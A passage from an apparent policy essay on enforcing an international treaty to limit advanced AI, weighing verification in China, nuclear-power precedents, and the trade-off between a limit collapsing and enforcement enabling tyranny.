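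China's civil nuclear industry suggests a partial solution. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it alongside two Chinese agencies, and the arrangement has worked fairly well even though both agencies belong to ministries under Party control. An AI treaty might therefore be able to rely on competent Chinese regulators whose work foreigners can check, even if those regulators aren't independent, although a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a reactor. Beijing could also send central inspectors, or use the Party officials who already sit inside technology companies. All three steps would make cheating harder, but the last two would also give the Party more control over AI.

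### Decades of delay without a police state

Governments have sometimes held back a technology for decades with ordinary rules. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear reactors would supply about 56% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. American companies did not finish any reactor begun after 1978 until 2023. Stricter regulation helped make new reactors too expensive, although nobody banned them. Meanwhile, the rest of the economy kept growing and the United States did not become a police state.

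Forbidden research doesn't always move abroad. Inventors tend to cluster in a few cities and countries with skilled workers and investors, and when regulation breaks up a cluster, it often doesn't form again elsewhere. Countries that ignore international rules seldom attract the best researchers. Copying an invention is also much easier than making one, so if the leading countries stop inventing, other countries have less to copy. A pause might also drive investors and talented researchers into other industries, which would slow algorithmic progress further.

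AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make it harder to restrain. Researchers can work from almost anywhere and send a finished model across the world in minutes. Electricity companies that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute. AI's economic rewards may also be far greater, though politicians have heard such promises about other technologies and can't be sure of them. Most of the precedents cover about 50 years, so they are weak evidence of whether a limit could last for centuries.

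The tyranny argument is therefore weakest for the first few decades, when ordinary inspectors might be enough to enforce a limit. But this does little to answer the fear of losing cures, because a worldwide limit could last fifty years without a tyrant if officials each year saw no reason to lift it.

### How a limit could do both

A treaty can stay in force after it has stopped working. The Soviet Union could hide its germ weapons programme partly because the biological weapons convention, which is still in force, had no effective means of checking compliance. A permanent AI treaty could fail the same way, with law-abiding countries giving up medicines and economic growth for decades while another country secretly continued its AI project.

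Better monitoring would make a collapse less likely, but it would also give the enforcers more power to abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lightly enforced limit has a 60% chance of collapsing and a 2% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny, while a strictly enforced limit has a 20% chance of collapsing and a 10% chance of leading to tyranny. Strict enforcement then makes collapse 40 percentage points less likely and tyranny 8 points more likely. Since a collapse would restart the race, which might still end well, strict enforcement is worth the added risk only if a restarted race has more than a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe as bad as the tyranny.
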